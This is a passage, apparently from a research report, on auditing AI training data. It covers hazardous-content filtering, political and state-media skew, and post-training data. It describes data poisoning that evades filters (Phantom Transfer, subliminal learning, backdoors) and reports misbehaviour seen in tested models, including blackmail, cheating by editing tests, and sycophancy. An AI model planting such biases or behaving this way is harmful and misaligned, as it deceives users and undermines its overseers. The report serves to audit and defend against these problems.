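To judge a filter thoroughly, an auditor would want the developer's definition of hazardous material, its keywords, its classifier and the documents it removed. All of these could help someone cause harm. A detailed keyword list shows which topics most worry specialists, and a classifier that finds hazardous pages in a training corpus can also find them on the open web. The removed documents are probably the most dangerous to share, because they could supply the dataset needed to retrain a filtered model, and O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining that dataset the main obstacle to retraining.

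As a compromise, the team published their code, their models and a random sample of 100 blocklist terms, but redacted the criteria their labelling model used to identify hazardous content and withheld the removed documents. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method but cannot fully judge what the team counted as hazardous. The team had faced the same problem because WMDP had not shared its keyword list.

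The main argument for giving auditors the filtering criteria is that a developer may have left something out. If a list omits a whole class of toxic chemicals, the filter can have perfect recall on everything listed and still let through every document about that class. Broad categories reveal little to an attacker, and WMDP already publishes its six biology topics with sample questions. Developers could reasonably share their categories with any auditor and limit access to the exact terms and removed documents to a few vetted specialists.

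An auditor can also test for omissions without seeing the list. The auditor brings a private test set, runs it through the filter on a computer that neither side fully controls, and receives only the recall for each category. If the filter catches almost nothing in one category, the auditor can report that without naming the missing terms. EleutherAI and OpenMined have demonstrated a related approach by searching for biological agents in a dataset that the searcher could not see. The public would still have to trust the auditor's test set, so a second group of specialists should review it.

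### Can a model rebuild what the filter removed?

Even a perfect filter removes only text about a subject, and a model may still acquire the same knowledge in other ways. Rathi and Radford point out that some training data improves an ability without containing the relevant knowledge. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents, and they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses.

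Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 says that any cyber skill the model shows "likely emerges from its general capabilities, rather than targeted training". This supports the worry about cybersecurity, where harmful work overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. It is weaker evidence for the same worry about biology, where some knowledge consists of specific experimental results that a model could not easily deduce.

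Maiwald and colleagues measured something close to rebuilding filtered knowledge in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed all viral proteins from the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As they scaled the models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 60%. The filtered models had apparently learned something useful about viruses from other proteins. Most of the loss from filtering was in a single family of viruses, so an average score would have hidden how little the filter affected some others.

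The best argument for the other side comes from the same experiment, in which the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found the same pattern with medical text. When they filtered out whole documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. That fraction fell to less than 1/7,000 when they removed individual tokens instead.

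These results are compatible because filtering can weaken a large model more, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and still leave it with more knowledge than a small one. The danger depends on what the filtered model can do, regardless of how much the filter weakened it. The largest language models in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests mostly measured recall of facts or prediction of text. These experiments did not show whether a frontier model that can reason at length could work out a hazardous procedure from ordinary laboratory methods. To find out, an auditor would have to give the finished model tasks that require such reasoning, both with and without a search tool.

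## Skew in pretraining text and its effect on a model's values

Value-relevant skew is an imbalance across the whole corpus, so a filter for hazardous science, which judges documents one at a time, cannot reveal it. An auditor who has measured the skew must also work out how much it changes the model.

### Text about how AI behaves

Web text about AI ranges from science fiction about murderous computers to research papers on deceptive models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model more likely to misbehave. They used the same model size (6.9 billion parameters) and amount of text (550 billion tokens) as *Deep Ignorance*, and started their baseline from that paper's unfiltered model. For a second model, they removed about 9% of the documents, which contained most of the discussion of AI. For others, they added synthetic documents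 in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. These made up about 1% of the tokens when spread throughout training.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The misalignment rate is how often a model picked the bad action. The researchers wrote the added documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503 as a check.

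| Training data | Before post-training, matched questions | Before post-training, other questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Badly behaved AI, at the end only | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI, at the end only | 1% | 1% | 9% |

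The last column is for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. All had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

The baseline model chose the bad action 45% of the time, only slightly less than the 50% expected from guessing, so the rise to 51% could mean that its answers became more random. The 74% result is much clearer evidence that the documents taught bad behaviour.

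To predict even the direction in which documents about badly behaved AI will affect a model, an auditor would need to know when in pretraining they were used as well as how many there were. A model trained on a corpus with 1% such documents chose the bad action 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to unwanted behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. When the documents appeared only at the end of pretraining, the rate after post-training was 43%, although the model was trained on one eleventh as many tokens of them.

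The researchers trained only one model on each mixture, and their models were too small for realistic tests. Fictional stories about virtuous AI were also much less effective than documents about situations like those in the test.

### How much survives in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to repeat the result on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, without safety training. The copies still ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues, but the differences were smaller. Their average scores did not differ significantly in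 tests where they acted as agents, such as impossible coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat.

Anthropic's experiments had a better result. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AI and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values the company wants Claude to have. In a fictional scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements from this kind of training also persisted through reinforcement learning. The two companies used different documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

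Later data can also overturn the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning ships to trade routes. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut that rate to 13%.

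In that experiment, an auditor who examined only the pretraining text would have made a badly wrong prediction. Examining only the fine-tuning data can also lead to a wrong prediction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand.

### Left and right in open corpora

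Political skew is easier to find in ordinary web text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples from open datasets, leaving out code, mathematics and non-English text. They then had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where neutral documents could be non-political or centrist.

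| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of Olmo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3 demonstrations | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

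For Dolma 3, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text is 1.73 to 1.82. That interval covers only sampling error, and the classifier's mistakes matter more. On web documents labelled by people, the classifier recognised 81% of left-leaning documents and 89% of right-leaning ones. Dividing each share by the matching recall rate raises the ratio to about 1.9. Using the recall rates for news articles instead, 59% and 75%, raises it to about 2.2.

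Neutral documents that the classifier wrongly labels as political are a bigger problem, because about 94% of the corpus is neutral. A false positive rate of 2% would account for almost a third of all the documents labelled left or right. The rate was 14% on news articles. It must be lower on ordinary web pages, since the classifier labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as political, but an auditor would have to check a sample of those documents by hand to find out how much lower. Ceron and colleagues also checked the direction of the skew without a classifier, using the known leanings of news outlets, and again found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles in the three datasets they could test this way.

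To measure the models' own leanings, the researchers asked each model to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, using 72 versions of each statement and prompt and 30 attempts at each version. They grouped the answers into eight issues, such as migration and social welfare, and compared them with the stances of training documents on the same issues. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match.

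Each correlation between a model's views and those in its training data rests on only eight issues, which weakens it as evidence that the data shaped the model's views. The pretraining corpora also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Correlation also ignores strength, so a model could hold the same pattern of views as its data twice as strongly and still score 1. Ceron and colleagues say their results do not show that changing the data would change the model's views.

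### State media and the Pravda network

Waight, Yang and colleagues tested cause and effect more directly in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, additional pretraining on text from China's state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. These documents were concentrated in the additional training, though, and would probably have less effect if scattered through the original pretraining.

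The same team looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus. They compared overlapping five-word sequences in each Chinese document with articles scripted by the state and articles from an official Communist Party study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports matches for 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The second figure is more useful to an auditor because most of the other documents have little bearing on how a model answers questions about China's leaders.

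Russia's Pravda network is a more suspicious case because its operators may be publishing for AI models rather than human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network appeared to be "grooming" language models. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model. The model's developers removed Pravda's domains from their training data. At 1,000 tokens each, 3.6 million articles would make up only 0.024% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, even if they all survived deduplication, but they could still supply most of its text about an obscure claim.

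NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, criticise that audit for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own test of four chatbots, 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda's stories. The researchers conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. However, only three of their 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims, so the comparison rests on few questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), describing earlier research in *Talking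 points*, notes that a propaganda network could also exploit data voids deliberately.

Neither test shows that Pravda changed a model through its training data, because the chatbots could search the web. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began using the network's social media posts instead, which suggests live search. Results also vary by product. NewsGuard found in May 2025 that Claude gave false information in response to only three of 45 prompts about the network's claims, without citing a Pravda site. An auditor could separate the effect of training data from that of search by repeating the questions with search turned off, counting Pravda's pages in the corpus before and after filtering, and looking for the disputed claims on other websites.

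### How to measure skew

An auditor would first choose the dimensions to measure, such as attitudes to migration, a particular government or AI itself. A single left-right score can hide differences between issues. Ceron and colleagues found that most datasets had clear stances on social welfare but hardly any on law and order.

Reviewers then label a random sample of documents as supporting a position, opposing it or neither. Ceron and colleagues summarise the result as

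stance = (support − oppose) ÷ (support + oppose)

which runs from −1 if every document with a stance opposes the position to +1 if every one supports it. Reviewers will disagree more about some subjects than others. When two people labelled 200 documents for the study, their agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection but only 0.48 for restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An auditor should report this figure for each dimension, because a small skew means little if reviewers cannot agree on the labels.

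Measuring skew takes a much smaller sample than searching for poisoned documents. A sample of 4,000 documents from Dolma 3 would contain about 154 left-leaning and 87 right-leaning ones, enough to put the left-to-right ratio between about 1.4 and 2.3 with 95% confidence, if the labels are right. But it might include only a dozen documents about any one policy. To measure skew on a single issue, the auditor should first find the documents that discuss it and then sample from those.

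Weighting the sample by how often the model sees each document can reverse a skew. Suppose 98% of a stored corpus has the same political balance as Dolma 3, and the other 2% is an opinion archive in which 15% of the text leans left and 45% leans right. The stored corpus leans left by about 1.3 to 1. If the developer shows the model the archive four times and everything else once, the training data leans right by about 1.2 to 1.

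How the auditor identifies sources can also change the result. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) looked for state media in another open corpus, FineWeb, by searching for the outlets' web addresses. State-media sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, about an eighth of the share that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX by matching text. The corpora differ, but in either one a search by address would miss state articles copied by other websites.

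### Choosing a baseline

An auditor needs a baseline to call any of these measurements a skew. One option is the web as crawled, before the developer filtered it, but that baseline changes as publishers block crawlers. Li and colleagues found that state media in English crawls fell from 0.36% of all pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. State media here includes both government-controlled outlets and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and the controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% to 93%. Multiplying these figures shows that controlled outlets grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the crawl, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change after 2024 mainly to publishers opting out of crawling.

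The figures also depend on how outlets are classified. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the US agency behind Voice of America as state-controlled in 2025. With the database's 2022 labels, the 93% becomes 82%. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) instead rates websites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared their links on Twitter. This avoids relying on experts' opinions of each site, but it measures who shares a site rather than what its articles say.

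Public opinion is another possible baseline. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares the leanings of eight models and five corpora on US Supreme Court cases with the views of survey respondents. An auditor using this baseline has to choose whose opinion to use, since a balance that matches American voters may look lopsided to Germans. The share of text that expresses a view may also differ from the share of people who hold it, because people with strong views may write far more than everyone else. For questions of fact, matching public opinion would be a poor goal. If a fifth of the public believed a false claim about a vaccine, few people would want a fifth of the medical text to support it.

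An auditor could use the developer's declared values as a more definite standard. Anthropic's documents about admirable AI are a deliberate skew relative to ordinary web text, but they are consistent with the company's published constitution. Comparing the corpus with the declared values could reveal hidden departures from them, such as an undisclosed collection of text praising the company's products. But a corpus skewed toward a political party would pass if the developer had openly declared its loyalty to that party. Many statements of values are also too general to imply any particular balance of text about tax or migration.

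Even a corpus with equal numbers of texts on each side depends on someone's judgement about which positions count as sides. Ceron and colleagues point out that giving every opinion equal space could mean including defences of Nazism. Hardly anyone would want a model to learn equally from examples of good and bad AI behaviour.

An auditor can compare the raw crawl with the filtered corpus to measure how far the developer's choices shifted the balance, even if the crawl isn't a neutral baseline. For example, if the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents rose from 1.8 to 3 during quality filtering, the auditor could ask which examples the developer had used to train the quality classifier.

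### Auditing the data or the behaviour

Ceron and colleagues argue that developers should document the composition of their data instead of trying to make it neutral. An auditor following that advice would publish the distribution, the labelling instructions and the error rates without declaring the corpus fair or unfair, and readers could apply their own baselines. The auditor would still have to judge which subjects to measure and what counts as support, and a regulator would have no pass mark. But an auditor who issued a verdict would also need to choose a baseline, and a single score might hide that choice.

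Others could reasonably argue that auditors should measure the model's behaviour, since that is what affects users. The experiments with text about AI support this view, because the same kind of document made a model better or worse depending on when it appeared in training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) gives another reason. It describes models that were fine-tuned on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then tested in settings where the same behaviour was wrong. An auditor who checked each example individually would have approved them all, yet misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%.

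Behavioural tests can miss a skew too. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training made Llama 3.1 8B look better aligned but left partisan structure intact inside the model. The two charter-trained models in the study by Baines and colleagues also gave similar answers when asked about their values, but one usually chose profit over the charter when it had to assign a ship.

An auditor can use measurements of the data to decide which behaviour to test. If state media supplies much of a corpus's Chinese text about political leaders, for example, the auditor has reason to question the model in Chinese as well as English. Waight and colleagues questioned commercial models in both languages, though they could not see the training data. Nine human raters, who did not know which language each answer had come from, judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75%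 of comparisons.

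## Post-training data: preference labels, reinforcement learning tasks and model-written text

A small amount of later training can outweigh any skew a model picks up from web text, as it did in the experiment with the shipping charter. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning post-training data alongside poisoning pretraining data as the main ways to subvert a model.

Post-training data is also the only part of a corpus that people could hope to read in full. The preference data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, contains 260,000 pairs of answers. At two minutes a pair, ten people could read them all in about five months. The same ten people would need more than 8,000 years to read the hypothetical corpus of 10 billion documents, even at one minute each. But reading all the post-training data could still miss problems, because several experiments have changed a model's behaviour with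 data that would probably look fine to a reader.

### What an auditor would ask for

| Material | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Which behaviour the model learned to copy |
| Preference pairs | What separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones |
| Instructions to raters | What the raters thought they were judging |
| Written principles, such as a constitution | Whether the labels match the values the developer declares |
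| Reward models | Which answers earn high scores, including answers the auditor writes |
| Reinforcement learning tasks and their graders | Whether a model could score well by cheating |
| Saved attempts and scores | What the model actually did to earn its rewards |
| Generation records | Which model wrote each synthetic item, and under what instructions |

Developers train a reward model on preference labels to predict which answers raters would prefer, then use its scores to train the main model. The reward model's errors can therefore affect far more answers than people rated.

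Rater instructions matter because a label may not record a real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters can share the same values and still disagree about what "helpful" or "harmless" means. Raters in a hurry may judge by superficial features, and raters who are required to choose an answer will do so even when they have no opinion. The paper recommends offering an "unsure" option and counting how often raters use it. An auditor could ask for that count and the time raters spent on each item.

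An auditor can look for wrong labels by scoring the pairs with a separate reward model and finding those where the rejected answer scores higher than the chosen one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applies this method to open preference datasets and finds that GPT-4's ratings in one of them, UltraFeedback, often disagree with the reward model's. People still have to read the pairs where the two disagree, because either could be wrong.

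### What preference labels reward

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited the values in preference data. The team labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by Anthropic, by the human value each expressed. "Information seeking" accounted for 37% of them, and "justice, human and animal rights" for 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on about 410,000 items from three datasets. People who checked 500 of the classifier's labels agreed with 84% of them.

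Obi and colleagues analysed both chosen and rejected answers, so their percentages show what the conversations were about, not which values the raters rewarded. The share for human rights would have been the same even if raters had rejected every answer that defended them.

A newer method avoids this problem by comparing the two answers in each pair. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks complex data down into features people can describe, such as "uses emojis" or "refuses the request". It then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for the answer's length. The paper covers seven datasets and found that the preferences in some of them conflicted. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage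 points. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer that mixes the two datasets may be training its model both to refuse and not to refuse.

The method also found preferences that few auditors would have thought to look for. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The method's main weakness as an audit is that its features captured only 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, so about a third of what made the labels predictable had no description. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, so auditors can learn little from the method about whether raters rewarded wrong answers.

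*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a way to turn preference pairs into written principles. An auditor could compare these with the developer's own principles and ask about any that don't match.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit of post-training data could predict what a model would learn from it. They used Dolci, Olmo 3's post-training dataset. For each group of similar preference pairs, they measured which features were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, then trained a model on the data and measured how its answers changed. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in those changes (R² = 0.9). When they predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, the figure fell to 58%, partly because many of those kinds each made up only about 0.1% of the data.

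The audit found pairs that rewarded complying with unsafe requests, and after training the model did refuse fewer harmful requests. It also found pairs that rewarded flattering people who had speculative theories about physics. The team had less success keeping the model from favoring questionable fan fiction. They filtered out the matching preference pairs, but the model still shifted toward it. They then found a much larger cluster of such stories in the demonstrations from the previous training stage. These were the probable source, and an auditor who checked only the preference pairs would have missed them.

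### Narrow data with broad effects

All these methods work best when the model learns roughly what the data shows, but it sometimes learns much more. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects. Later researchers reproduced this effect, known as emergent misalignment, in several model families and sizes. In a related experiment, models fine-tuned on 19th-century bird names sometimes answered as if it were still that century.

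An auditor who read the insecure code would probably notice that it was bad, but might expect it only to make the model worse at programming. The bird names would raise no suspicion. The effect is also hard to predict from the data alone. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning gives some indication of which answers will go wrong. The same dataset might therefore do more harm to one model than to another. An auditor could test for this by fine-tuning a copy of the developer's model on each suspicious part of the data and asking it about unrelated subjects.

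### Traits passed on through numbers

In emergent misalignment, the data at least contains something that a person could connect to the result afterwards. Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment as follows:

1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
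2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student often named cats. In similar runs with wolves, one student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, although no reader could have found a reference to wolves in the lists.

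The effect normally requires the teacher and the student to come from the same base model. It almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, a Chinese model, on numbers written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the effect arises because telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and a student trained on its output learns the same shift. In the paper's experiments, the student always learned the shift, even when its answers showed no sign of the preference.

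Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is too fragile to pass on traits dependably. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction it had seen in training. Demonstrations also usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

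These are good reasons to doubt that a few stray number lists could corrupt a frontier model, but they don't rule out the effect in other settings. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also produced the effect in Llama models that had shown almost none, by adding 16 tokens to the opening instruction or training a different part of the model. An auditor would therefore need to know the training method as well as the data.

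### Phantom Transfer

A post-training dataset is unlikely to contain numbers in bulk. *Phantom Transfer* adapts the attack to ordinary questions and answers. The researchers told a teacher model to answer prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples, briefly and while feeling warmly about a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, including "Parliament" and "sterling". A language model then checked each remaining answer three times and rejected it if it detected any trace of favour. One surviving answer defined an API as "A software intermediary."

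Student models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on data from Google's Gemma 3, named the target when asked for its favourite thing of that kind. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it.

| Target | A random tenth of the data removed | Filtered by a model told about the attack | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
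| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The filter in the third column was given details of the target, the method and the teacher, along with examples of the bias, but it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The researchers had checked that their filters worked on cruder attacks, and a similar judge caught every example in datasets built to give a model a Hitler persona or a hidden bias through Israeli dishes. None of the 11 defences they tried, including a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, reliably stopped Phantom Transfer.

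Paraphrasing worked better than the paper suggests when it calls the reductions from its best defences marginal. Each figure is based on 50 questions and could be off by as much as 14 points, but paraphrasing lowered the rate for all four targets and removed most of the effect for Stalin. Even so, a developer that paraphrased its whole dataset would have ended up with a model biased towards Reagan.

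Unlike ordinary subliminal learning, the attack worked between unrelated models. After training on Gemma's answers, Llama 3.1 8B named Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3 14B did so 96% of the time. The attack worked best with open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, perhaps because they give the teacher more choice of words.

Most of the datasets in Phantom Transfer were entirely poisoned, though. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share, so 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, needed only about 250 documents to plant a backdoor through pretraining text at every scale they tested. An outsider who slips in a few examples would probably fail with Phantom Transfer. Someone who controls the teacher model, or a contractor that supplies a large part of the data, would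 have a much better chance.

Questioning the trained model detected the simple version of the attack. A judge decided that "something is off" in every test of the models biased towards Reagan, compared with 30% of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the researchers made the bias appear only after a trigger. They did not test whether people reading the data could spot what the filters missed.

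### Recovering a hidden instruction

Hu, Koyejo and Potts have since developed a defence that looks at the dataset as a whole. Suppose a teacher wrote answers *y* to prompts *x* while following a hidden instruction. Of all possible instructions *s*, the hidden one makes the teacher's answers most probable on average. In other words, it gives the lowest value of

loss(s) = average of −log p(y | x, s)

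where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Nobody can try every instruction, so their method, SALVE, starts with a string of adjustable numbers in the place where the instruction would go and tunes them until they fit the data. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences with the lowest loss.

In 18 of 20 runs, SALVE identified a teacher model's favorite animal (cats, dogs, eagles or owls) from lists of numbers the model had generated. Seven other methods of searching for the teacher's instruction never identified the animal. SALVE worked even on data that had not changed a student model's preferences, so an auditor could use it to find a trait that has not yet shown up in any model.

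The researchers also tested SALVE on preference data. From a public collection of 740,000 pairs, they selected the 25,000 that best matched the preferences of a model told to be sycophantic, and did the same for a model told to be evil. All the pairs were genuine, so the bias came only from the selection. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three runs recovered an instruction that revealed the trait. Randomly chosen pairs almost always produced bland instructions.

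For now, SALVE is better suited to raising suspicions about a dataset than to showing that it has no hidden traits. The researchers tested it only on data built to carry such traits, and a single instruction may capture only the strongest effect in a mixed dataset. The recovered text can also include things the model made up, such as a warning about carbohydrates in one of the instructions to flatter people.

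### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

A model can acquire a hidden trait without an attacker planting it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found such a trait in Olmo 3. They asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time after it. The later reinforcement learning stage left the rate about the same.

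The preference pairs contained no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in 11 conversations, and the model did not give in wrongly in any of them. A language model scored every pair and found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones, so the labels did not favour agreement in general either.

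The cause was the choice of models used to write the answers. For 125,000 of the pairs, the developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the chosen answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answer, so that Olmo would learn from the difference in quality. But the large model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and Olmo learned that difference too. When Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, the rate of giving in was 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the tiny model's answers became the chosen ones, it fell to 0.6%.

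They then trained models on answers from 15 different pairs of teachers. The best predictor of a student's sycophancy was

ln(s_C ÷ s_R)

where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in. It accounted for 76% of the variation between students.

The team filtered out up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible, using a method that had worked on another unwanted behaviour, but the model remained as sycophantic as before. About 75,000 randomly selected pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so it did not depend on a small set of bad examples.

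Bhalla and colleagues had examined the same data and found that preference training barely changed their model's scores on general tests of sycophancy. They used a different base model, and their tests covered more than giving in to objections. An auditor who reports that a dataset does or doesn't teach sycophancy should specify what kind. The result from Blank and colleagues comes from models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and may not hold for much larger ones, but it concerns a dataset that a respected developer had used and published.

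### Recording where synthetic text came from

With a record of which model wrote each answer, an auditor could have predicted Olmo 3's problem without reading any pairs. The auditor would have tested the two Qwen models, seen that one gives in far more often, and warned the developer before training. If many models wrote the answers, the auditor can average their rates, weighting each by the number of answers that model supplied. For example, if three quarters of the chosen answers came from a model that gives in 40% of the time, and the rest from one that gives in 8% of the time, the combined rate for the chosen answers is 32%.

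Blank and colleagues wanted to do this for Tülu 3, another open model. They couldn't, because its published data includes the text of every pair but does not specify which model wrote which answer.

Recording the teacher model's name is not enough, because the same model can produce both clean and poisoned data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Gemma 3 wrote both kinds of answers, and only its instructions differed. A useful record would include the teacher's exact version, full instructions and sampling settings, and every filter applied to its output. It should also list the models that supplied the teacher's training data, since a trait could pass through several generations of models before anyone tests for it.

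A developer could omit the incriminating instruction from the record, by accident or on purpose. SALVE suggests a way to check. In the experiments with animals, the recovered instruction fitted the data better than the teacher's default instruction, with an average loss of 0.437 compared with 0.516. An auditor with access to the teacher could run the same search on the developer's synthetic data to see whether another instruction fits better than the recorded one. A search will nearly always find some improvement, so the auditor should also have the teacher generate fresh answers under the recorded instruction and run the search on those. A much larger improvement on the developer's data would be a reason to ask questions. The check would be weaker if the developer had heavily filtered or rewritten the answers.

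### Reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset

An auditor can inspect the tasks and graders used in reinforcement learning, which are files, before training begins. The model produces its attempts during training, and each attempt depends on how earlier scores have changed the model. Repeating the training with another random seed would produce different attempts. A developer therefore cannot publish a hash of the attempts in advance, which proof protocols that need fixed data would require.

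Reading the tasks is not enough, because a harmless task can teach a bad habit if its grader has a flaw. Bhalla and colleagues give the standard formula for where such training ends up, in the ideal case where it reaches its optimum:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r ÷ β)

The reward for an attempt is r, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 to any program that passes its tests and 0 to any that fails, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the ratio of passing to failing attempts by about 148. Suppose the model can also pass by editing the tests, which it does in 1% of its first attempts.

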